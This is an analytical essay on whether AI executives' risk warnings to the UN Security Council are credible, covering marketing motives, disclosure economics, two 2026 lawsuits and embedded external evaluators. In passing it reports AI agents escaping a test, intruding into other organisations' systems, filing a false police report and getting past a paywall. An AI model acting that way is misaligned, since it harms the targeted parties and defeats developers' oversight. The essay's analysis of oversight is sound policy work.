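Real briefings differ in other ways. They cover more than one kind of danger, since a model might be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. The Council has fifteen members who want different responses. Amodei and Altman also expect to meet governments again, so a false alarm could damage their credibility later. That gives them more reason to be accurate, although listeners must wait years to judge a forecast about the next decade.

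### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that says its product could endanger humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors and customers. It was reasonable to suspect a commercial motive in September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Borenstein and Peltz, the executives also praised the technology's benefits in the same speeches, and Altman talked about "giving people more power over their own lives".

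Bengio replied to the Council that independent experts had validated the evidence. That is a good answer for the summer's incidents, because Hugging Face and Australia's government both described intrusions into their own systems, and neither had any reason to promote OpenAI's agents.

Incident records are a weaker answer to doubts about the future. Records of a break-in can show that agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, but not that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, as Amodei said, or that "We could lose control of the future to AI", as Altman said. A government can therefore accept the incident reports in full and still be unsure about extinction. Bengio acknowledged that the future was "uncertain and debated". The day before the briefing, AFP's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported that the UN's AI panel, which he co-chairs, had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

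The details of the disclosures also count against the charge that the company only wants to look powerful. A company with only that aim would be unlikely to report its own models' reckless behavior, which could deter customers such as banks. However, outsiders would probably have discovered some of these incidents anyway, and a company that expects exposure may prefer to disclose them first.

Industries that have misled governments about danger have usually played it down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "deny and delay" strategy in which companies keep asking for more evidence to put off regulation. Warnings do not fit that pattern, but a company could still use them to delay regulation by asking for years of international talks about standards while opposing any law.

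A company's warning can be true and also be good marketing, so a government learns more by asking which parts outsiders have confirmed than by guessing an executive's motives.

### Making a warning worth more

Hearing speakers with opposed interests would help states judge a company's warning. If Anthropic and Meta want different rules but both call a danger serious, neither company's interest easily explains the agreement. If they disagree, Council members at least know where to ask for evidence. The Council heard Clark and LeCun seventeen months apart, so nobody could put one man's claims to the other. In September 2026 it heard three companies together. They disagreed about open models and secrecy, but no company speaker is reported to have argued that the danger was small.

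Competing companies can also share an interest. OpenAI and Anthropic would both gain from rules that favour closed models, so their agreement on such a rule would be weak evidence in its favour.

Checkable evidence changes what states can learn from a company's warning more than an extra speaker does. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes one tradition in economics in which speakers can lie freely, as in Sobel and Crawford's model, and another in which they can withhold information but cannot falsify it.

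If companies cannot falsify their results, governments can learn from a company's silence. Suppose that governments know every developer has run the same test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, and that every developer wants to look safe. The developer with the best result publishes it. Governments then assume that the silent developers did worse on average, which gives the next best a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst result has no reason to publish.

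Each company chooses its own tests, and outsiders may not know that a test took place. The OECD's reporting scheme does not solve these problems, because its staff do not verify companies' answers. A common test with a public list of the companies that have taken it would come much closer to solving them.

Declaring interests is easier and quicker. A delegate who knows what a speaker stands to gain, as the cheap-talk model requires, can judge which way the speaker may lean. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes a similar point about a group of academics who called for evidence-based AI policy, some of whom had conflicts of interest that their text did not make clear. It also reports that most academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. A disclosure rule that applied only to executives would therefore miss many academics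 with ties to these companies.

When a company discloses its interest, listeners still don't know how much to discount its claims. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know their own ignorance seek expertise from companies that are "not disinterested". Knowing about that interest does not give a small foreign ministry a second source to check the company's claims against.

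By asking questions, members can turn a general warning into claims that somebody could check. They might have asked Altman which model escaped, on what date, who noticed, and whether an outside group had seen the full record. An executive can avoid such questions, but only in public. Asking how worried the speaker is would only produce more statements that nobody can check.

The members also need staff who understand the answers. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know more and can produce more statistics. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments and civil society build their own expertise with funding from outside industry. Liberia or Panama may not be able to afford a testing institute, but the Scientific Panel could help elected members prepare questions before a briefing.

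### Two lawsuits

Speaking publicly also became legally riskier for AI companies in 2026. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They claim that the companies' public support for slower development is an illegal agreement between competitors that could harm paying customers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

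Amodei repeated his call for slower development at the Security Council five days after the subscribers sued. The timing makes the call a little more believable, since dropping the subject would have been safer. But American antitrust law gives companies considerable freedom to ask governments for rules, even jointly, so a speech to the Council may have carried less legal risk than a conversation with Altman.

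Four non-profits brought a different case on 12 November, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. They want a court order rather than damages. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to block the most advanced models over fears "voiced by the companies' own leaders". Opponents were using the executives' admissions against the companies, as supporters of public briefings might have hoped.

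The plaintiffs cite incidents as well as warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape, which it says OpenAI discovered only days later. The plaintiffs also allege that AI agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs, mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks in its headline.

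The risk of a penalty improves communication only if it is greater for lying than for telling the truth, as it is in a securities filing. These two lawsuits meet that condition less well. An executive who gives an accurate warning may supply evidence for the non-profits, and one who sincerely calls for restraint may supply evidence for the subscribers. An executive who says nothing gives both groups less evidence.

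The lawsuits could therefore make warnings rarer but the remaining ones more credible. Governments could limit the drop in warnings by protecting prompt, accurate incident reports from some uses in court, as aviation regulators do with certain safety reports. The protection would have to exclude liability for the harm itself, or companies could escape that liability by reporting it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

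In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside organisations examine their work from within. This could help governments more than another speech, because someone other than the company would have seen the evidence. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
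|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, plus other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Company's control over METR's or the assessors' reports | No veto; can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic appears to give METR deeper access. A person with an employee's access can come across a problem that nobody asked about and that an agreed scope may exclude. METR staff might be able to tell whether Anthropic had postponed a release because of a bad test result, which would help governments judge Amodei's promise to slow down when necessary. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

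OpenAI's arrangement is broader, with four organisations that use different methods. They are less likely to all miss the same thing, and a company would find it harder to charm or wear down all of them. But a delay can matter a great deal when governments are about to meet, because a report published in October can't help ministers who vote in September, even if OpenAI has removed nothing from it.

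METR works inside both companies, so it could in principle compare them by the same standards. It would also lose a lot if both shut it out. A policy analyst raised this problem with Wei and colleagues in the 2024 interviews, before either arrangement existed, saying that auditors attend the same events as the people they audit and may absorb their outlook. Separate funding would help, as would a rule against companies ending an evaluator's access because they dislike a report.

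Bengio asked for more than this in September. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before releasing it, and to carry compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to judge the risk accurately, and developers could not simply ignore them.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Both have daily access, but a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can do little more than publish what it finds.
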